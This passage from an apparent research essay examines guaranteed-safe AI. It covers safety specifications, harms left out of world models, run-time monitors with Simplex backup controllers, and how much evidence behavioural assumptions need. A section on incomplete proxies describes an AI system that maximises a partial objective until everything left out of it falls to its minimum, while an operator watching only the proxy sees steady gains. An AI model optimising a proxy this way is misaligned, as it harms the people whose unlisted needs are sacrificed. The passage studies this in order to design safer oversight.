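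Bargaining theory can make the trade-offs precise, but it needs a baseline as well. The thesis doesn't commit to a particular solution. In the best-known one, by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two districts have to share 12 hours of power cuts a year. Without an agreement, cuts are less well coordinated and each district loses 8 hours. If the first district accepts $x$ hours, the product is

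$$(8 - x)\,\big(8 - (12 - x)\big) = (8 - x)(x - 4),$$

which is largest at $x = 6$, an equal split. Now suppose that without an agreement the first district would lose 10 hours and the second 6, because the first has older cables. The product becomes $(10 - x)(x - 6)$ and is largest at $x = 8$. The district with the worse cables gets twice as many hours of cuts as its neighbour. Both are better off than before, but the bargain preserves the disadvantage that the first district started with. Residents who deliberate about the rule could reject that starting point as unfair, which is a good reason to hold the deliberation before anyone calculates a bargain.

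### Limits instead of a wellbeing score

Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded scores, such as a score for human wellbeing that the AI system would maximise in place of these limits. They argue that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A controller that has to keep every flat at 18°C or above can stop once it has done so. If it had to maximise the tenants' reported comfort instead, it would keep searching for actions that raise the reports, including ones that don't make anybody more comfortable.

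Bounding the score is not enough to prevent extreme measures. A probability can't exceed 1, but a controller designed to make the probability of warm flats as high as possible can keep taking more extreme measures to raise it from 99.99% to 99.999%. The specification removes this incentive only if it sets a threshold, such as 99%, and gives no credit for exceeding it. In the formal definition, the permissible set provides this threshold.

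The main objection is that a threshold turns a disputed value into a convention. People chose numbers such as 18°C for a warm enough home or 0.5 for the utility of a disabled life, and these can look more objective than they are once they are inside a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague concept with controversial edge cases. A threshold can also be harsh near the cutoff, since a plan that leaves a flat at 17.9°C fails while one that leaves every flat at exactly 18°C passes, even if the tenants could easily have had 20°C.

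Maximising a score doesn't avoid conventions, though. It needs more of them, because every outcome must have an exact value relative to every other. Sawant and Stensrud show how much can depend on these values. They score the six possible outcomes in the tuberculosis example on two scales from 0 for death to 10 for a cure without side effects. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order. The first gives latent tuberculosis a 5 and the extensively resistant form a 3, while the second gives them 8 and 1. The average scores are:

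| Treatment | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The first scale ranks strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst, and the second reverses the order. A maximiser has to choose one scale. With a threshold, a verifier can use both and approve only options that pass on each, since the 2024 paper allows a system to have several specifications. If the required average is 5, both antibiotics pass but giving no treatment fails, so people who disagree about the scale can still agree on what to rule out. If the required average is 5.5, all three options fail on at least one scale, and somebody has to decide whose values take priority.

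## Harms to people that the model leaves out

If a person's safety depends on something the world model lacks, an approved plan can injure her even though the proof contains no error.

### Two houses with the same description

Suppose a town has 12,000 homes in six districts of 2,000. On a winter night, the town is short of power for nine hours, and the grid controller has to keep one district switched off throughout. The controller proposes a rota that cuts off each district once, for 90 minutes. The world model records how long each district is off and allows for switches that reconnect a district up to 15 minutes late. The specification requires every district's outage to stay under two hours. The longest possible outage is 105 minutes, so the verifier proves that the rota complies.

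A man at 14 Station Road needs an electric ventilator to breathe, and its battery lasts one hour. The power-cut rota leaves him without the ventilator for at least 30 minutes, while his neighbours at number 16 use candles for the evening.

Let $a(x)$ be the model's description of a real situation $x$, and let $V$ be the verifier's verdict on the rota, which depends only on that description. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the rota kills somebody and 0 if it does not. Now compare the real town $x$ with a town $x'$ that is identical except that the man has moved away. Then

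$$a(x) = a(x') \;\Rightarrow\; V(a(x)) = V(a(x')), \quad \text{although } h(x) = 1 \text{ and } h(x') = 0.$$

Any verifier that works from this description must either approve the rota for both towns or reject it for both. A faster computer or a stricter proof checker would not change this. A sound abstraction would not help either, because a model can include every way the electricity might flow and still have no variable for what depends on it.

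The verifier can still protect the man by rejecting the rota in both towns. An engineer who thinks of ventilators, but does not know who has one, could limit every outage to 60 minutes. The controller then proposes two 45-minute cuts per district, each of which lasts at most an hour if a switch is late. This plan passes, but it may not be safe either. The second cut starts four and a half hours after the start of the first, so if the first ran late and emptied the battery, there have been only three and a half hours to recharge it. If a full charge takes four hours, the battery will last about 52 minutes, and the second cut can last 60. The engineer's limit is right for a full battery, but the model does not include the battery's charge, so it treats a full battery and a partly charged one as the same.

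### Relevant to the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every effect "relevant to the safety specification". That requirement does not catch this omission, because the ventilator does not affect how long a district is without power.

A reviewer who applies the requirement asks what could change each quantity in the specification. For district outages, she would find late switches, fallen trees, and residents who all turn on their heaters when the power returns. She would miss the ventilator because it doesn't affect any of the specified quantities. The requirement can therefore reveal missing causes of a harm the specification includes, but not harms it leaves out.

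A broader specification, such as "nobody dies because of the plan", would make the ventilator relevant. But the verifier would then need a formula that connects outages with deaths, and whoever writes it has to know which household equipment keeps people alive. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, like the outage limit. A level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want in every context. It would let the relevance requirement catch every omission that matters, but nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that general-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm, while task-specific systems often allow narrower ones. A grid controller is task-specific, so a narrow rule is likely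 to look sufficient.

### Optimising with something left out

An omission becomes more dangerous when the planner can gain by exploiting it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a machine whose owner has given it an incomplete list of what she values.

The world has $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. The owner's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Every attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The machine's proxy utility $\tilde U$ depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. The proof also assumes *complete optimisation*, meaning that the machine eventually brings $\tilde U$ as close as possible to the highest value that resources allow, or raises it indefinitely if there is no highest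 value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were not, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards $\tilde U$. That would increase $\tilde U$, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and wellbeing, passes through a balanced state, and cannot push any attribute below zero.

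| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce, but later does more harm than good. An operator who monitors only the proxy sees it rise the whole time.

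The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls to any chosen level $u$ or lower. Trade-offs must become bad enough that every sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or undesirable, which formally means that the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this general guarantee. Without it, a machine can optimise some incomplete proxy forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

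The result applies to the long run and gives no estimate of how soon utility falls. It also assumes that the machine can trade any attribute for any other within the resource limit, which is often false. For example, a grid controller that can only switch whole districts cannot turn off a person's lights while leaving their ventilator on.

### Plans that only have to satisfy a bound

The theorem assumes complete optimisation, but a controller that only has to keep outages under two hours can stop at the first rota that meets that limit. The theorem therefore does not imply that the controller will push anything to a minimum.

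A bound does not protect the omitted quantities either, because every rota under two hours passes, whatever it does to the man in Station Road. His risk depends on how the controller chooses among these rotas. If 4% of them would kill him and the controller picks one at random, his risk of death is 4%. But controllers usually select by some criterion, such as cost. If each cut costs £40 in switching, six long cuts cost £240 and twelve short ones cost £480. The long cuts kill him, but a controller that selects the cheapest passing rota will choose them.

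The controller is optimising again, now to minimise cost, so the exchange argument applies to anything that neither the cost nor the specification includes. A bounded specification therefore makes the planner less likely to sacrifice omitted quantities only if the planner isn't optimising something else among the plans that meet the specification.

### Omissions in a car, a power grid and a hospital

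None of the following three systems had a formal proof of safety, but each made decisions that relied on an incomplete description of people.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each switch it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm.

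The car first detected the pedestrian from about 100 metres away, and at that speed it could have stopped within 30 metres by braking hard. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks contributed to the crash.

The software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Any specification that forbids collisions covers Herzberg, so under the relevance requirement a modeller would have had to include people who cross anywhere. A reachable set based only on walking speed would have contained her path, but adding the rule that pedestrians use crosswalks would have excluded it.

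On 9 October 2019, the utility PG&E began cutting off power to more than 700,000 customer accounts across large parts of northern California to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. PG&E was supposed to give advance warning to customers in Medical Baseline, a programme for people who depend on medical equipment. In a 2021 decision that penalised the company $106 million, the California Public Utilities Commission found that PG&E had failed to notify about 50,000 customers across three shutoffs that autumn. About 1,100 Medical Baseline customers received no advance notice. These counts of missed warnings do not show how many people were injured.

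Here the utility and its regulator both knew about the danger, and a register of vulnerable customers existed. The register was still an incomplete list of the people at risk, because customers have to apply to join it. If an engineer copies it into a world model, a household that has medical equipment but never applied will appear to have none. The model includes the relevant variable, but its value is wrong, and the verifier will approve plans based on that value.

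The third system was a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for programmes offering more attention from doctors and nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

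The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A verifier could have correctly certified its cost predictions as accurate and unbiased. A better model of costs would not have exposed the problem, because illness was not part of the specification. The researchers found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with health records, which it was not designed to predict. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted a combination of health and cost, reduced the disparity in chronic illnesses by 84%.

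### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from what people could lose and then examines the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. First, the analysts list unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controller receives. Third, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit each control action, to perform it at all, to perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Fourth, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

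For the rota, the loss might be "a resident dies", and one control action is "switch off a district". When the analysts ask whether an outage could last too long, they have to ask for whom, which can lead them to the ventilator even though the specification mentions only districts. The control diagram would also show that the controller receives no information from inside people's homes.

STPA is therefore suited to finding missing harms as well as missing causes, particularly when every component works as designed. It does not supply facts about the people affected, so a team that knows nothing about home ventilators may write only "residents are cold and in the dark." Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had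 not been told about. These results are encouraging, but the summary comes from the method's developers, and finding more scenarios than another method does not show how many remain undiscovered.

### Asking the people affected

The man in Station Road knows about his battery, but a random survey probably won't reach him. A sample of 200 of the town's 12,000 homes has a 1.7% chance of including his. A home-care nurse or a patients' organisation could tell the engineer about ventilators in a single conversation. Consultation on rare harms should therefore start with people who are likely to know about them.

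Engineers also need to talk to people besides their customers. The University of Oxford says its SAGEflex project aims to give power system operators the confidence to adopt AI control of household devices. Operators know what overloads a transformer, but a household is more likely than they are to know that its battery also backs up an oxygen concentrator.

Consultation works best for needs that people can recognise and describe. It would have been much less useful for finding what the hospital algorithm left out. A Black patient who was not offered extra care could not see her score or compare it with those of equally ill white patients. Finding that omission took data on thousands of people. Consultation also misses people who don't respond, as California's register shows.

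New needs appear after a consultation ends, so the specification has to change as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how revising a proxy can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so the proxy includes the right attributes. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the owner should stop or change the proxy. Each step improves true utility if she always includes the most sensitive attributes, the machine wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If the machine may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch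 it off immediately. The proof also assumes that the owner knows the sensitivity of every attribute, including those missing from the proxy. It therefore helps an owner who cannot give the machine a full list of her values, but not one who omits something because she doesn't know it exists, such as home ventilators.

### Counterexamples from AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues say that AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them and generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. An earlier proposal by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, goes further. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) describes AI "elicitors" that help people express what they want in the language of the world model. Some elicitors would search for plans that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly reject. Dalrymple now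 considers the draft largely outdated, but the auditing tools that Safeguarded AI aims to build use the same idea. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

Whether such a search can find an omission depends on the language it uses to describe counterexamples. If it only combines the world model's own variables, it can produce a night on which a district loses power twice, but never one on which a ventilator stops. People who review the first case may still think of ventilators themselves. A language model that describes the night in ordinary English could suggest the missing variable, because its training data probably covers power cuts and home ventilators. It cannot identify a ventilator at number 14, or an out-of-date local register, unless somebody provides that information.

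Auditors also need to estimate how many hazards are still missing. They can use the method ecologists use to count fish, which compares two independent catches. If engineers list 20 hazards, an AI system lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. The lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are missing. The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text might list 20 and 15 hazards with 14 in common. The estimated total would then be 21.4, and the search would appear almost complete because the models had found 21. If there are really 30 hazards, they have missed nine.

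These sources describe research aims and report no trials, so there is still little evidence for this remedy. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie describe the elicitors as a way to red-team the specification. They also concede that the proposal's method for handling uncertainty, checking a plan against a set of world models, does not solve the problem of "unknown unknowns". If no model in the set includes a ventilator, the worst case across the set will omit any harm involving one.

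### Penalising side effects

A planner could also leave unchanged whatever its instructions do not mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the proxy measures true utility with every omitted attribute held at its initial value. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. The designer doesn't have to say how much each omitted attribute is worth, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it is hard to make a planner hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

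Practical versions therefore penalise change in general. The planner maximises

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward for its task, $D$ measures how far the world under plan $\pi$ differs from the world under a baseline plan $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI system had never existed.

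Such a penalty can prevent harms that nobody thought to list, if those harms come with changes that the model records. For example, a robot that avoids moving furniture will also avoid moving the chair that a blind resident uses to find her way. But if the model leaves out a ventilator, $D$ does not change when the ventilator stops.

How $D$ measures change also matters. If it counts the minutes each home is without power, one 90-minute cut and two 45-minute cuts get the same penalty, although the shorter cuts are much less dangerous for the man. Much of the experimental evidence comes from gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which the programmer knows every object. These experiments are useful for comparing penalties, but they cannot show whether a penalty protects something the programmer left out.

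### Protecting the boundaries of persons

Dalrymple proposes protecting people's boundaries as a broad specification, building on work by Andrew Critch. Critch describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a fence around a family's yard. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects this work and Dalrymple's comments on it. Dalrymple considers the aim far less ambitious than specifying human values, and hopes that a rule about boundaries can avoid a long list of separate harms.

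The mathematical version uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from its surroundings, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. Write $V_t$ for the state inside a person at time $t$, $B_t$ for her boundary and $E_t$ for her surroundings. A simplified condition for an intact boundary is

$$I(V_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, B_t) = 0,$$

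where $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the surroundings reveal about her next internal state once one knows her present internal state and her boundary. A bullet that passes through her skin within one time step makes it positive. The condition doesn't mention bullets, so it also covers weapons that the specification's writer has never heard of.

The condition does not cover the case of a man whose ventilator stops. The ventilator affects him by pushing air through his airway, which is part of his boundary. When it stops, the pressure there falls and his body responds. Every effect on him still passes through the boundary, so the condition holds while he suffocates. A commenter on the compilation makes the same objection on a larger scale: an AI system could automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves and then stop maintaining it.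 The compilation's author replies that if the system had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft and so a violation. That answer requires the specification to include promises as well as physical boundaries.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that a specification would probably need a few requirements besides boundaries, such as clean air and clean water. Kolly and Segerie add that the boundaries proposal should work against violence and pandemics but would probably not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Of the three cases above, only the Tempe crash involved an intrusion into somebody's body, and a ban on collisions would already have covered it. PG&E's customers lost their supply, and the hospital's patients missed out on care.

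The rule can also forbid too much. In Dalrymple's example, an overzealous protector would prevent a patient from having tumour surgery they had consented to. Critch's idea of boundary protocols might allow for consent, but Dalrymple does not yet see how to work out the mathematics. Another commenter asks how much of a toxin someone may feed a person before it counts as a violation, since people all breathe out carbon dioxide near each other. Someone would have to set that threshold, as with any other proxy.

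Support for the proposal is theoretical so far. One commenter cites work by Dalton Sakthivadivel which found that such boundaries are common in complex systems. That makes it more plausible that a program could locate them, but it is not evidence that protecting them keeps people safe. Dalrymple's original hypothesis also concerned existential safety, meaning the survival of humanity, rather than everyday safety. It holds that a set of features people can understand would be enough to make existential safety highly probable. Kolly and Segerie report that he is optimistic about finding rules that work for a few weeks, until a better solution is available, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

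His 2022 draft also suggests that, as a minimum, everyone should keep access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. This would protect the man in Station Road if the model recorded that he needs electricity to breathe.

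## Checking assumptions about people while the system runs

A proof about people can stop being true after the engineer has finished it. Drivers may get used to automated cars, a town may get a new electricity tariff, or a patient may start working nights. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest using a run-time monitor to check a guaranteed-safe system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. If the monitor finds any, a simpler and more trustworthy backup controller takes over.

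Even a system that predicts accurately needs to check its assumptions about people while it runs. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that engineers have validated for a particular range of environmental conditions. On the road, the car has to detect when conditions fall outside that range and work out what the change means for safety. A system likewise has to detect when its assumptions about people no longer hold and work out how that affects safety.

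### Turning assumptions into conditions

A program can check an assumption only if someone has written it as a condition on measurements. Four assumptions from earlier examples show how much these conditions differ.

| Assumption in the proof | What the monitor measures | Observations needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s | Her speed | One, apart from sensor error |
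| Pedestrians cross in front of the car at most half of the time | The share who cross | About 270 encounters, if the true share is 60% |
| Fewer than 43% of car owners cancel the charging delay at once | Cancellations across the town | One evening |
| A patient never misses two tablets in a row | When she opens her pill box | Two days |

The figure of 270 is for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change. A fleet of cars could collect that many encounters in a day, but the pooled share might hide one crossing outside a school where 80% of the children step out. Worst-case limits are easier to monitor than rates, because a single measurement can show that a limit is wrong. The measurement also has to capture the assumed behavior itself. For example, a pill box can record that the patient opened it, but not that she swallowed the tablet.

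### Handing over while the backup can still help

The handover usually uses the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems with many components. It pairs a main controller that performs well but is unverified with a backup controller simple enough to verify. A monitor, usually called the decision module, checks what the main controller is about to do and switches to the backup if necessary. Because the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, engineers can change the main controller without repeating the verification, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

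The main controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded to the aircraft's path, so it did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious. Such a monitor works regardless of why the person fails, but it needs a good prediction of what will happen next, which is easier to make for a diving aircraft than for a pedestrian.

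A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller earlier, while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on.

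Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$, the backup takes $\rho$ seconds to start braking, and it then brakes at $b$. A person ahead may run towards the car at up to $w$. The car will be stationary before they meet if the gap is at least

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(\rho + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

With $v = 10$ m/s, $\rho = 0.5$ s and $b = 8$ m/s², this is $11.25 + 1.75w$ metres. If the model limits her to 2 m/s, the car needs 14.75 m. If she is 16 m away and starts to run at 4 m/s, the monitor detects immediately that she has broken the limit, but the car now needs 18.25 m, so it will still be moving when it reaches her.

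The backup was too late because its proof relied on the assumption that had just failed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. Here, the main controller could plan smooth driving on the assumption that people walk at 2 m/s, while the monitor calculates the handover distance on the assumption that they run at 4 m/s. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the gap can shrink by 1.4 m between checks, so it has to switch to the backup at 19.65 m. This is the usual method of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change.

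The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup controller to stay in charge for a minimum time so that the system can stabilise. That suits a car that has swerved, but if a person caused the switch to the backup, the monitor also has to check that she has left the road or that the original assumption about her holds again.

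The monitor and backup can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, and that a crash of their shared operating system could disable both. Ammann envisions certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as one composite system. The proof for that system would also have to cover the delay between detection and braking.

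### Predictions that become less certain after a surprise

Switching to a backup is a drastic response when a person has only walked round a puddle. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead make the robot's predictions less certain when a person does something unexpected. They use the noisily rational model, in which a higher $\beta$ makes a person more likely to choose the action with the highest value. But they treat $\beta$ as a measure of confidence in the robot's model, because a person who seems irrational may just have a goal that the model lacks.

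Let $b_t(\beta)$ be the probability that the robot assigns to a value of $\beta$ at time $t$. When a person in state $x_t$ makes movement $u_t$, the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta')\, b_t(\beta')}.$$

Suppose she can walk straight on, which has a value of 1, or step to the left, which has a value of 0. With $\beta = 3$ she walks straight on 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ she does so 62% of the time. The robot starts with equal belief in the two values, and she steps left. The probability of $\beta = 3$ becomes

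$$\frac{0.047 \times 0.5}{0.047 \times 0.5 + 0.378 \times 0.5} \approx 0.11.$$

The chance that her next three steps are all to the left rises from 2.7% to 4.8%, if the values and $\beta$ stay the same. A robot with a 3% limit could previously have planned a path through the place where those steps would take her, but now it has to go around. The robot becomes cautious faster than it recovers, since it takes five expected steps to restore its confidence after this one surprise.

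The region can expand only as far as the modelled movements allow. In the example used by Fisac and colleagues, the person walks at about 1 m/s or stands still. Even at $\beta = 0$, when she is modelled as picking movements at random, the prediction does not include a sprint. The robot also keeps a running average of her walking speed, but this average lags behind sudden changes.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them around a simulated four-rotor drone. They compared the updated $\beta$ with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's model, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than the others. Both fixed versions, including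 the low-confidence one, came closer to the person. When people walked to an unknown goal, the three versions kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

These results support updating, at least for people who ignore the robot. The model assumes that people ignore it, and recorded people cannot react to a drone. The safety certificate is weaker than it sounds because the planner rejects a path only if the chance of a collision at any single moment exceeds 1%, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Suppose a path has ten moments with a 0.8% chance of collision each, and each collision would happen on a different route the person might take. The total risk is 8%, yet the planner accepts the path. Fisac and colleagues reply that the robot replans continually and can change course as the estimate rises, which is reasonable if it has time. A verifier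 would still need an upper bound on the risk of the whole path.

Lu, Bui and colleagues made such predictions much faster by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026). Their program updated the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. It updated the predictions for five people 11 times a second while a real robot drove among them in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at an average of 0.7 m/s.

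The robot was too cautious at first, because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast movements for anyone the camera classed as stationary, but the predictions then no longer covered a stationary person who suddenly walks off. If one of the two planners found no collision-free path in time, the robot continued on its previous path, which may no longer have been safe. A Simplex design would have switched to a verified stop. The researchers observed near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real people. People also adjusted to the robot, which the predictions did not take into account.

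### Missed departures and false alarms

Neither experiment measured how often the program missed a real departure from the model or reacted to one that had not happened. The closest figure comes from Koschi and Althoff, whose program had to raise its acceleration limit for pedestrians in 6.91% of cases. They attribute most violations to sensors and maps, so many of these cases were probably not caused by unusual behaviour.

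A low error rate per check can still cause many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks once a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of checks, or 3.6 times an hour. If people break the assumption once in 100 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these cases, there are about 360 false alarms for every real one.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. If an undetected departure injures someone one time in ten, the monitor prevents about 0.1 injuries in 100 hours. If each alarm makes the car stop abruptly and more than one stop in 3,600 injures someone, the monitor causes more injuries than it prevents.

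The designer could require two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 280 hours. But at 10 m/s the car travels another 10 m while it waits for the second alarm, so the handover distance has to grow. The errors also may not be independent, since low sun can dazzle a camera for minutes.

### How much evidence a behavioural limit needs

The $3/n$ rule for error-free steps also applies to hours without a violation. If people break an assumption independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times per hour, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which is 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/n$.

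To show with 95% confidence that people violate an assumption less than once in a million hours, engineers need three million hours without a violation. That is 342 years of continuous driving for one car, or 125 days for a thousand cars. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Commercial aviation allows some failures at most once in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Applying that standard to an assumption about pedestrians would require three billion hours of observation without a violation, which is impractical.

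The same rule applies to the million miles without an intervention in the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. From that record, we can be 95% confident only that the car fails less than three times per million miles, and 63% confident that it fails less than once.

If people's behaviour changes, hours recorded before the change may no longer be good evidence of how they behave now. Suppose people never break a limit during the first 2.9 million hours, then get used to the cars and break it five times per million hours. After another 100,000 hours, there is still a 61% chance that nobody has recorded a violation. In that case, the rule gives an upper bound of one violation per million hours, while the true rate is five times as high.

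An engineer who trusts only the last month of data gets 720,000 hours from a thousand cars, no matter how long they have been on the road. At best, those data can show that the violation rate is below about 4.2 per million hours. About 4,200 cars could bring that limit below one per million hours, but cars in the same city on the day of a marathon do not provide independent evidence.

A good monitor reduces the amount of evidence needed, provided that the backup works every time. If people break the limit less than once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses fewer than 1% of violations, undetected violations happen less than once in a million hours. Engineers can support the first claim with 30,000 hours without a violation, and the second with 300 staged violations that the monitor catches every time. This gives 95% confidence in each claim and at least 90% confidence that both are true.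 Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components, provided that their failures are independent. Violations and missed detections might not be independent, because in heavy rain people run for shelter and cameras capture them less clearly. In that case, 300 tests on a dry track could greatly overstate the monitor's reliability.

### Guarantees with an expiry date

Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying a system for a limited period. If nobody successfully verifies it again before that period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because the verifier has fewer possible futures to cover.

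Renewal makes the system safer only if it includes new observations that can reveal an error. Without them, splitting the earlier example of 1,000 steps into 20 periods of 50 leaves the chance that the world model stays right throughout at 0.37. If the checks catch nine out of ten errors early enough for the backup to prevent harm, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps without an uncaught error is about 0.90.

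The renewal period should depend on how quickly the relevant behaviour can change. It is a fraction of a second for a pedestrian's path, but might be a month for a charging tariff, with an extra review whenever the price changes. The old plan must also end somewhere safe in case the new proof is late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes controllers that verify commands as they run and fall back on a stored safe sequence when time runs out.

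Delgrange would go further and have verification continuously compare a learned model with the real environment. One technique would accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model that fits the data. This is a sensible rule for updates, but existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. Delgrange also suggests that a verifier could direct exploration towards critical regions when the safety margin becomes too small. In a warehouse, a robot could then drive close to workers to find out how they react, so it should collect such data in simulation or at a speed that cannot injure anyone.

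### When stopping is dangerous

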